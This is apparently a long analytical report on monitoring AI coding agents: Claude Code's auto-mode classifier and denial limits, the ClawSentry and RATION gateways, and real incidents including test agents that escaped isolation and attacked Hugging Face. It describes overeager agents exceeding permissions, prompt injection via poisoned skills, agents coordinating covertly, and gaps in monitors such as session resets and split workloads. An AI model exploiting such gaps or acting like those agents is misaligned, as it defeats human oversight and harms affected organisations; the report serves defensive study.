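The security software in Sophos' study checks what a coding agent does on a computer. Many agents also have to ask the developer before taking certain actions. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads files freely but asks before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) and network connections. The gateway holds each of these calls, and the developer reviews it in place of an analyst.

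Developers approve nearly every permission prompt. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and deserves approval. Better evidence is that many developers avoid the prompts. According to the August post, 62% of users have turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

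Developers who are asked to approve many actions can start clicking "yes" without reading, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. It resembles alert fatigue, but the consequences are more direct. An analyst who ignores an alert usually fails to investigate something that has already happened, while a developer who approves a prompt without reading it allows the action to run.

### A classifier in the developer's place

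In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, reviews calls in the developer's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview for people who would otherwise switch off all checks. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan.

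Many calls never reach the classifier. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes the order of the checks. The user's rules come first and can allow or block calls. Claude Code then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, except for a list of protected ones. The classifier reviews the rest, mainly shell commands and network access.

The classifier reviews a call in up to two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If its answer is to block, it processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of calls.

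| Test set | What the figures measure | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous calls through. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. For example, a user asks it to clean up old branches of a project, and it also deletes the copies on the shared server. The reviewer missed about nine of 52 such actions (17%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

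The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It removed the results because a file or web page might contain an attacker's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

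After a block, the agent gets a denial and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block.

### What 1,053 testers approved

To compare auto mode with manual review, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

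The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode's classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

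Anthropic was testing its own product in an artificial setting. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database and knew less about which servers mattered. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands each side blocked, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain the decline over the session.

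Even so, the gap is so large that the setting alone is unlikely to explain it.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that people stop reading prompts, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A language model graded the harm. Developers may choose manual approval for riskier work, which would raise the manual approval figure even if both kinds of review were equally good.

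### Tests by other researchers

In the hardest independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel an old computing job when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%.

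This is partly because the classifier doesn't review edits to files in the project folder, which Anthropic exempts because developers can usually inspect and undo them. The agent made 93 of the changes this way. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested a spring 2026 version, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and added rules. But the results show how much the error rates depend on the work. A developer who gives vague instructions on a shared system can expect more errors of both kinds than Anthropic measured.

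Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compared auto mode with five other existing approval systems on 682 tasks. At least 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with each of the six. Their own system, which runs a command in an isolated copy of the project and checks its effects before approving it, reduced this to 6.7%. They used another company's model as the classifier, so their result applies more to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic sells.

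Outsiders can't easily test the classifier on its own, because Anthropic doesn't offer it as a separate system or release its source code. *Ajar* (2026) therefore measured it inside Claude Code. When the agent declined to make a call intended as a test, the call never reached the classifier.

Anthropic commissioned two other tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic used them to improve the classifier, and its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents through the text they read, and none of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks off, only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so we can learn very little about the classifier from this test.

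### Three denials in a row, or twenty in a session

Auto mode pauses when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Claude Code then goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either number.

Both limits are frequency rules with no time window, so an attacker gains nothing by waiting. A Claude Code session can have at most 19 denials before the user gets a prompt, however long it lasts, whereas AegisAgent's risk-tier rule allows up to 96 denials a day indefinitely without firing. But both Claude Code limits use the session as their correlation key, so denials from separate sessions don't add up.

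The limits also cut off a deny storm. An agent that would otherwise cause 1,000 denials in a burst gets three before a person has to answer. If the agent keeps asking after each refusal, the user faces a series of prompts, which could wear them down.

According to Anthropic's documentation, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials, while the total resets only when it reaches twenty and causes a pause. The consecutive limit catches an agent that keeps running into the same obstacle, and the total limit catches one whose denials are scattered through ordinary work. If a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request, Claude Code blocks the agent's action but doesn't count the denial toward either limit.

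The limits depend on the classifier's accuracy, because a dangerous action that it misses counts as allowed. If an agent makes one dangerous attempt after another and the classifier misses each with a probability of 17%, the chance that it blocks the first three is 0.83³, or 57%. In the other 43% of cases, at least one dangerous action runs before the pause. With the 70.3% miss rate from the ambiguous requests, the chance that it blocks the first three is under 3%.

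### How often chance would reach the limits

Harmless work can also reach the limits through false alarms. If each harmless action has the same probability p of a false denial, independently of the others, the average number of reviewed actions before three denials in a row is

(1/p³ − 1) / (1 − p)

and the average before twenty denials in total is 20/p. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, these come to about 15.7 million and 5,000.

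| Reviewed actions in a session | Expected false denials | Chance of three in a row | Chance of twenty in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 1 in 79,000 | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 5,000 | 20 | 1 in 3,100 | 53% |

Under these assumptions, three denials in a row would almost never happen by accident. The limit of twenty would mostly affect very long sessions, much as AegisAgent's risk-tier rule affects busy agents.

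But false denials are unlikely to be independent of one another. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the agent is working on and the servers already linked to it. If a task requires repeated uploads to the company's own cloud storage, the classifier may block every one. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that repeated denials for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. If the agent tries another way to reach the same goal, the classifier may block that for the same reason.

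If the overall rate of false denials is still 0.4%, but each one has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a run of three starts about once in 2,000 reviewed actions. A session with 200 reviewed actions then has nearly a one in ten chance of reaching the limit, compared with one in 79,000 if false denials were independent.

The 0.4% rate may also be too low for other companies, because it comes from Anthropic employees. At the 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues measured, even independent errors would produce three denials in a row after about 44 reviewed actions on average.

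Field data from the software company Gusto don't show whether the classifier stopped anything dangerous, because the number of correct denials is unknown. About 10% of Gusto's sessions include a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could produce a similar figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false denial.

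### When no person is present

Developers also run Claude Code in scripts, where nobody can answer a prompt. According to Anthropic's engineering post, Claude Code ends such a run when it reaches a limit on denials. But according to the documentation, which describes later versions, it instead refuses the action and lets the agent keep working, unless the developer has connected another tool to answer prompts.

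If the documentation is right, the limits do little in an unattended run. The classifier still checks each call, but an agent can continue after 200 denials just as it can after two. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives a hijacked agent more attempts, and the classifier may miss one of them.

A company can fill part of the gap by connecting Claude Code to a program of its own that receives the exact input of each action the classifier denies. The program could send these denials to a security team's monitoring system and apply a frequency rule across sessions. It could also raise an alert at the third denial in a row, even though the agent keeps working.

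### Giving the decision back to the user

When a user is present, reaching a limit passes the decision from auto mode to the user. People did much worse than auto mode in Anthropic's study, where testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. Suppose 100 sessions reach a limit, ten of them because of a dangerous action. If users approved dangerous actions at the testers' rate and approved all the harmless ones, 90 stalled tasks would resume, but eight or nine dangerous actions would run. If auto mode kept refusing, it would stop all ten dangerous actions but leave the 90 tasks stuck.

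There is still good reason to ask the user, because the classifier typically makes mistakes about what the user meant and which systems belong to the company, and the user often knows both. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment, so they couldn't show how much that knowledge helps.

People may also pay more attention to a prompt that appears once a week than to one that appears every minute. Two of Anthropic's findings are relevant, though neither tests this. The testers did better early in a session, when they had seen fewer prompts, but even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of the permission prompts, so they do read some dialogues. But they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the program, which doesn't require noticing any danger.

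A direct test would show developers the dangerous command after three visible blocks, in a project they know. Anthropic has not published such a test. The result would probably depend on what the developers had learned from earlier pauses. If most of those pauses happened because the reviewer lacked context about the company's own servers, developers might start to approve these prompts automatically too.

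In most sessions, Claude Code gives only "Blocked by classifier" as the reason for a denial. Its list of recent denials shows the agent's description of each shell command rather than the command itself, so a user who relies on that list is trusting the agent under review. The actual command is in the conversation, but the user has to look for it.

Users can also change the settings to require a prompt before particular commands, such as every upload of code to a shared server, even in auto mode. These prompts appear whether or not the classifier has already refused other actions. For actions that should never run, a company can set deny rules, which neither the classifier nor a tired developer can override by approving a prompt.

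## ClawSentry and RATION: remembering what an agent has been refused or has used up

Claude Code's limits count how many actions the classifier has blocked, but don't track what the agent was trying to achieve. If a gateway refuses an agent's command to delete a folder of saved passwords, the agent could put the same deletion into a script or use a file tool instead. It could also work toward a forbidden aim in small steps, each of them allowed. A monitor that judges each call separately would check all of these calls without connecting them.

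Two systems add memory to the monitoring of agents. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that stores what it has refused and compares later calls with it. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) keeps running totals of what an agent has used during a task, such as the number of emails it has sent, and steps in when a total gets too high.

### What counts as the same attempt

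ClawSentry reduces each call to its effect, mainly the capability it needs and the target it acts on. A shell command, a script and a file tool that all delete the password folder therefore look the same. When the gateway refuses or holds a risky call, it stores a short record of the call's effect for the session. It checks new calls against these records before doing anything else.

ClawSentry uses fixed rules to recognize an exact repeat of a refused call. If the agent has switched tools and the match is uncertain, ClawSentry sends the call to its most thorough reviewer. In the remaining doubtful cases, a language model judges only whether the new call follows up on an earlier refusal. The model does not decide whether the gateway blocks the call.

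The calendar agent from the invented log, which tries the same refused update six times, would produce one record and five matches. This helps an analyst, who sees one repeated attempt instead of six separate denials. But a match doesn't prove bad intent. In Sophos' data, Codex kept trying different ways to download Python, and ClawSentry would probably connect those attempts too.

The finance agent, which is denied a different action every 20 minutes, would leave 72 refusal records but no matches, because each action has a new effect. The archive agent, which reads customer records and emails them out 40 minutes later, would leave no refusal record because the gateway never refused anything. The refusal memory helps only after a first refusal, and only if the attacker keeps pursuing the same aim.

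Another approach is to look for known sequences of actions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor with seven detectors for multi-step attacks, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and sending it to a web address. The detectors don't need an earlier refusal, but they recognize only the sequences that somebody has written down.

### Three tiers and a risk score

ClawSentry's first tier applies fixed rules without using a model. The second has a language model judge the call once, using 25 patterns taken from a published list of risks to agents. The third tier is an agent that investigates over several turns. It can read files and the session's history, but it can't run commands, change anything or use the network, so an attacker who misleads it can make its review wrong but can't use it to control the computer.

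The first tier settles the clear cases. A dangerous tool used on stored credentials is critical at once, while a plain read of an ordinary project file is normally low risk. For other calls, a score helps decide which tier should look at them. With the high-security settings that Wang and colleagues used in their tests, it is

score = (0.40 × danger + 0.25 × session risk + 0.15 × distrust) × (1 + 0.70 × injection / 3)

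Danger is the highest of three ratings, for the tool, the target and the command, so the same danger isn't counted three times. Session risk reflects what the agent has done recently, and distrust reflects how little the company trusts the agent or its workspace. Injection measures signs that somebody has planted instructions in the text. It multiplies the rest, so suspicious text matters more when the action itself could do harm.

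Scores from 0.50 are medium risk, from 1.20 high and from 1.80 critical. An action with a danger rating of 2 scores 0.80, which is medium, if everything else is zero. If earlier risky actions have raised the session risk to 2, the same action scores 1.30, which is high. But in the tested settings, risky actions stop counting after 300 seconds, so an agent that waits slightly more than five minutes between them scores 0.80 each time. The refusal records don't have this weakness within a session, but they only cover effects that the gateway has refused or held.

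Session risk also rises when an agent works unusually fast. Ten calls to one tool within five seconds set it to 2. Twenty calls to one tool within a minute, or 60 calls in total, set it to at least 1. These rules miss an agent that calls one tool at a steady 19 times a minute, or 27,360 times a day, unless operators lower the thresholds.

### Why raising the risk is easier than lowering it

The second-tier model may raise a call's risk level without clearance, but to lower it, the model needs a separate clearance that the system validates and that covers only that call and its effect. Even a valid clearance does not override a finding from a hard rule. If the model is unavailable, the first tier's decision stands, and a call that needed closer review stays blocked or on hold until it has a valid clearance.

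This asymmetry exists because the reviewing model has to read text that an attacker may have written. A log entry might falsely claim that the security team has already approved a deletion. Even if the model accepts the claim, that alone doesn't release the call. The model may also block a legitimate action by mistake, which is annoying for the user but usually easier to repair than a deleted folder.

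In Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, the second stage can overturn blocks from the first. This removes most false alarms but lets through more calls that are dangerous. ClawSentry accepts more false alarms to catch some of those calls. AgentTrust goes further and always takes the more severe of its rules' and its model's verdicts, so the model can't soften a verdict from the rules.

An attacker can also exploit the asymmetry to make a deny storm easier to cause. Text that merely looks alarming may be enough to raise the risk assigned to harmless calls, and the gateway will then hold or refuse more of them.

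### Results on poisoned skills

Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry mostly against poisoned skills. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts for a task, and a poisoned skill also contains an attack. ClawSentry therefore has another part that reviews each skill before the agent first uses it. In the main tests, it refused suspicious skills outright.

The main benchmark, SkillsSafety, has 155 cases. The researchers ran it with five combinations of agent software and language model, including Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with GLM-5.1. Without ClawSentry, between 33.5% and 49.7% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the combination. With ClawSentry, between 9.09% and 15.03% succeeded.

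That is a large drop, but the comparison has weak points. The researchers took the figures without protection from the benchmark's published results instead of measuring them again. Wang and colleagues write that both of their benchmarks were built independently of ClawSentry, but eight of ClawSentry's ten authors also wrote SkillsSafety. The researchers also left out runs that failed for technical reasons. For Claude Code with GLM-5.1, this removed 34 of the 155 cases, more than a fifth. If all 34 had been successful attacks, the rate would be 31.6% instead of 12.4%, hardly better than the 33.5% without protection, though that is very unlikely.

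SkillInject, a benchmark by other researchers, gives similar results. The success rate of attacks hidden inside a legitimate task fell from 27.7–53.9% to 2.6–14.3%. In the best combination, Codex with GPT-5.4, it fell from 39.6% to 2.6%, and the agent completed almost as many legitimate tasks as before. Kimi CLI's task completion rate fell by about 15 percentage points.

The researchers tested four of the combinations on 58 harmless tasks with harmless skills. The agents completed all of them without ClawSentry and 98.7% with it, or about three failures in some 230 runs, so ClawSentry doesn't get its results by refusing everything. But tasks that agents always complete are probably fairly ordinary, and a company's more unusual jobs may cause more false alarms.

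### What blocking costs when a skill is poisoned

The share of completed tasks on SkillsSafety fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points with ClawSentry. To find out why, Wang and colleagues ran 60 cases in four versions with Codex and GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No skill | 26 |
| Clean skill | 30 |
| Poisoned skill, no ClawSentry | 19 |
| Poisoned skill, with ClawSentry | 15 |

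Of the 15 tasks lost between the second row and the last, the poisoned skill accounts for 11 and ClawSentry for four. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to the attack, which is fair. But the first row shows that an agent with no skill did better than a protected agent with a poisoned one, 26 tasks to 15. They explain that the package has already shaped the agent's plan by the time the gateway refuses something, so a refusal stops the bad plan but doesn't restore a good one. Starting the task again in a new session without the package might recover much of the difference, but the new session would have no record of what the gateway had refused.

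### How much the refusal memory contributes

Wang and colleagues also switched off one part of ClawSentry at a time, again on 60 SkillsSafety cases with Codex and GPT-5.4. With every part on, 12.73% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 19.30% without the refusal memory and 23.73% without the review of packages.

These percentages correspond to seven successful attacks in 55 usable cases with the memory and 11 in 57 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the memory's effect on the attack success rate runs from a drop of 20 percentage points to a rise of seven. The memory probably helps, since the mechanism makes sense, but this test is too small to show how much.

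A comparison with a set of pattern rules for Claude Code also suggests that memory helps. The rules check each call separately, and 57.1% of the attacks succeeded against them, compared with 58.3% with no defence and 8.6% with ClawSentry. But ClawSentry also reviewed the packages and used language models, so the gap can't be attributed to memory alone.

The memory triggered 483 times in 300 runs with five reviewer models, or about 1.6 times per run. This fits LEANGUARD's finding that agents tend to repeat refused calls. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the matches were correct.

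In the same runs, the first tier handled 8,310 events. The second tier reviewed 1,036 of them and the third 114, so model reviews equaled 13.8% of the events. At the company with a million tool calls a day, that rate would mean 138,000 model reviews, including nearly 14,000 full investigations. Ordinary work should need fewer, because every run here contained a poisoned skill. The 13.8% excludes 689 reviews of packages.

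All the attacks came from existing collections, so none was designed with knowledge of ClawSentry's rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rules could look for rewordings that get past them.

### RATION's hard rules and running totals

ClawSentry's memory stays empty if an agent never does anything forbidden. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, so a gateway that checks each call separately would allow every restart, and the service would never become available.

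RATION therefore draws up a policy for each task before the agent starts. A language model extracts any limits from the user's request. It reads only the request, not the files or web pages that may contain an attack. Some limits apply to a single call, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum of $200 per transfer. Others apply to the whole task, such as a maximum of three emails. The gateway blocks any call that would violate a limit.

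RATION derives the rest of the policy from the records of similar tasks. Another hard rule allows only the tools that agents used in those earlier runs. RATION also sets thresholds for total tool calls, calls that change something or contact an outsider, and tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes). By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of that count across the harmless earlier runs.

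The totals have no time window, so an agent limited to three emails per task breaks the limit with its fourth, even if it sends it six hours after the third. The hard rules would also stop the archive agent in many cases. The gateway blocks emails to anyone else if the user named a recipient, and it blocks the email tool entirely if earlier archive tasks never involved email. The theft would get through only if the agent regularly emails outsiders and the user didn't name a recipient.

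But RATION counts only the calls it allows, so the finance agent could collect its 72 denials without coming any closer to the threshold for total calls. Refused calls add only to the token total, because the model still has to write each attempt. If an attacker needs 200 refused attempts at 500 tokens each and the token threshold is 17,000, the agent would pass it on the 35th attempt. ClawSentry stores refusals but keeps no lasting count of the actions it allows, so the two systems would cover some of each other's gaps.

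### A limit that grows by half

When an agent passes one of the learned thresholds, RATION holds the call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. If the agent still judges the call necessary, it can propose it again. RATION also multiplies the threshold by 1.5 after each interruption, so that it doesn't interrupt the agent at every further call.

| Interruptions so far | Threshold compared with the original | If the original was 20 changes |
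|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 45 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 67 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 101 |
| 10 | 58 | 1,153 |

An agent that has to make 1,000 changes would face ten interruptions if the threshold grew by half each time, and 98 if it rose by a fixed ten changes. If the threshold never rose, the agent couldn't make a 21st change, however good its reason. Growth by half is the most practical of the three for a long, legitimate job.

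This helps an attacker, because after four interruptions the agent can make about five times as many changes as in nearly all normal runs, and each further interruption allows more extra changes than the one before. The learned thresholds therefore slow an attack but never stop it.

The interruption also goes to the agent, which the attacker may control. A model distracted by a planted instruction may well return to its task when it rereads the request, but an intruder with a stolen token will send the call again. In Narasimha's worst case, where the attacker chooses every call, only the hard rules would still work. Du and colleagues suggest asking the user instead when one is present, which would help if the user reads the question.

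Sending every interruption to an analyst would create too many alerts. Each threshold is set so that about 5% of harmless runs exceed it, so 5% to 15% of harmless tasks would exceed at least one of the three. At a company with 20,000 tasks a day, that is 1,000 to 3,000 a day. A third interruption on the same total would be a better reason for an alert, because by then the agent has passed 2.25 times the original threshold.

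### How RATION performed

Du and colleagues ran RATION on four benchmarks in which outside text tries to hijack the agent.

| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks, without and with RATION | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | GPT-5.4 | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4.1 | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
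| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | GPT-4.1 | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

The DTap row is the most informative, because the near-zero results on AgentDyn and AgentDojo come from an old model, GPT-4.1. The researchers chose it because the attacks there hardly ever worked on GPT-5.4, even without a defence. On DTap, one attack in six still succeeded. One of the 13 other defences they tested on DTap allowed only 11.2% of attacks to succeed, but its agents completed just 27.3% of their tasks under attack.

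RATION also tests its parts by adding them one by one. On AgentDyn, the rules for single calls, which come from the user's request, cut successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding the request's limits on totals reduced this to 9.1%, and adding the list of allowed tools reduced it to 5.9%. The learned thresholds brought it down to 1.4%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the learned thresholds didn't change the rate of successful attacks. Limits on accumulated use can therefore make a difference, but the firm limits stated by the user did more than the flexible, learned ones.

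In another test, with no attacker, agents had to read a web page that turned out to be missing. Without a defence, the agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 runs, typically searching parts of the site it had not been asked to search. With RATION, none of the 12 runs was unsafe, while the best of the six other defences in this test had three unsafe runs. The sample is small, but the result suggests that running totals can also restrain a faulty agent, whose individual steps often look reasonable.

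Du and colleagues also tested RATION on the telecom tasks against an automated attacker that knew how RATION works and could try up to 200 times per task, learning from each failure. The attack success rate rose from 6.4% for the standard attacks to 15.7%. Every successful adaptive attack worked by changing the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and repeated the search, the rate fell to 1.2%. These tests are stronger evidence for RATION than Wang and colleagues have for ClawSentry, though the attacker still had to succeed within a single task.

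The learned part of the policy also needs good records. The researchers had no real ones, so they generated artificial tasks for it to learn from, and the share of harmless tasks that agents completed on ASB fell from 80.0% to 48.3%. Real records have to be free of attacks, and if a company recalculates thresholds from recent runs, a patient attacker can gradually shift them, as with the baselines described earlier.

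### When the session ends

None of these benchmarks tests an attack spread over days. Each case is a single task that starts with the memory empty. ClawSentry keeps its refusal records for one session and RATION keeps its totals for one task, so an attacker who can start another session begins again with both empty.

An outsider may easily be able to make an agent start new tasks. Suppose the agent starts one for every customer email, and RATION limits it to three outgoing messages per task. Someone who sends 100 emails could make the agent send up to 300 messages without breaking the limit. If the gateway refuses something in one session, ClawSentry treats the same attempt in the next session as new. AegisAgent's risk-tier rule is much cruder, but it counts each agent's denials over an hour, so a new session doesn't reset the count.

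A company could keep the records longer. Neither team has tested this, so the costs below are rough estimates based on the earlier example of 1,000 agents, each with 20 tasks, 1,000 tool calls and about four denials a day.

Storage needs would be small. If each record takes 200 bytes, the company's 4,000 denials a day add up to less than 300 megabytes a year, and RATION's totals are only a few numbers per agent.

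Protecting privacy is harder, because a useful record has to include what the agent tried to do and its target, which may be a patient's file, an employee's email address or the name of a secret project. A year of such records would reveal a lot about what people had asked their agents to do. If the company stored only a hash of each target, as AegisAgent does with the arguments of a call, the gateway could still recognize an exact repeat. But it couldn't detect that two slightly different targets are related, which is much of the purpose of ClawSentry's memory.

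False matches would probably be the biggest problem. Suppose that a harmless call is mistaken for an unrelated earlier refusal in one of every 10,000 comparisons. If records last for one session, each agent has two tasks a day that contain denials, each with about two records and 50 calls, which produces at most 0.02 false matches per agent per day, or 20 for the whole company. If records last 30 days, each agent compares all of its 1,000 daily calls with about 120 records, which produces 12 false matches per agent per day, or 12,000 for the company. Merging identical refusals would lower that number, since agents tend to repeat their mistakes, but it would still be far higher than with session records.

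Old refusals also go out of date. An agent may have lacked a permission in March that it was granted in April, so a monitor with a long memory would need a way to delete records when permissions change. An attacker could also plant refusals on purpose, for example by getting the agent to attempt something forbidden with the accounting database, so that legitimate work on that database looks suspicious for weeks. It would be safer for an old refusal to trigger a closer review than to block a call by itself.

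The totals are easier to carry over, because a count of emails per agent per month reveals little and can't match the wrong target. But a monthly limit has to allow for a busy month. An attacker who adds no more than the difference between a quiet month and a busy one would still go unnoticed, unless the company uses something like CUSUM to track small increases over time.

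## Three incidents: what was noticed, when and by whom

The benchmarks for ClawSentry and RATION test one task at a time, but real attackers have run many agents at once. A spy group did so with Claude Code in 2025, and agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company in July 2026. A third incident involved an Australian government portal.

### An espionage campaign in harmless-looking pieces

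In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a handful.

The group's software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. A monitor that checked one request at a time would have found little to flag.

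The speed was harder to disguise, because at its peak the campaign made several requests a second. AegisAgent's runaway-agent rule fires when an agent takes ten actions within 30 seconds. It would catch a single agent taking two actions a second after about five seconds. But if 30 agents split that work equally, each would take only two actions in 30 seconds, and the rule would never fire.

Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection, which suggests that duration mattered at least as much as request rate. That is plausible, because coding agents normally make short bursts of calls but don't spend days probing other people's networks. Anthropic doesn't attribute the detection to the request rate, which it cites mainly as evidence that the model did most of the work without human help. Anthropic doesn't describe the rule or classifier that raised the alarm,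 so other companies can't copy it.

Anthropic also gives no date for the first request, so the detection delay is unknown. Claude kept track of the work across sessions spanning several days, so the delay was probably at least that long. After the first signal, Anthropic investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so the first signal probably didn't reveal all the accounts. Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it.

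### Hugging Face: 46 hours over a weekend

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security holes. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents in the test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

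According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on Saturday 11 July at 16:07 UTC. The last action that Hugging Face recovered dates from Monday 13 July at 14:14, according to its account in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents therefore had about 46 hours on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, says that a language model sorts the company's security signals and that the connection between several of them revealed the attack. The company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible.

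Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a technical timeline. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several monitoring systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts or connected them while it was still running. The two accounts are compatible if the signals that revealed the attack were connected late.

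Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed the response. But the change would have helped only if the software had rated the signals as severe, which it apparently didn't.

The log was also too long for a person to read. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. At five minutes per item, an analyst would need 1,467 hours to review the actions, and reviewing only the clusters would still take 523 hours, or months of work. Language models did the analysis in hours. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers.

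### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | Who noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Its report describes no response |
| 27 June | A port sweep in the research network | A monitoring tool, then the responders on call | Traced it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
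| 5 July | The failure of a software package service that the agents shared | Monitoring systems, then responders | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI | A monitoring tool | Began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Responders | Contacted Hugging Face and linked the two investigations |

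Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June, however, the detection tool did report the sweep, a kind of port scan. The responders traced it to the right test and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

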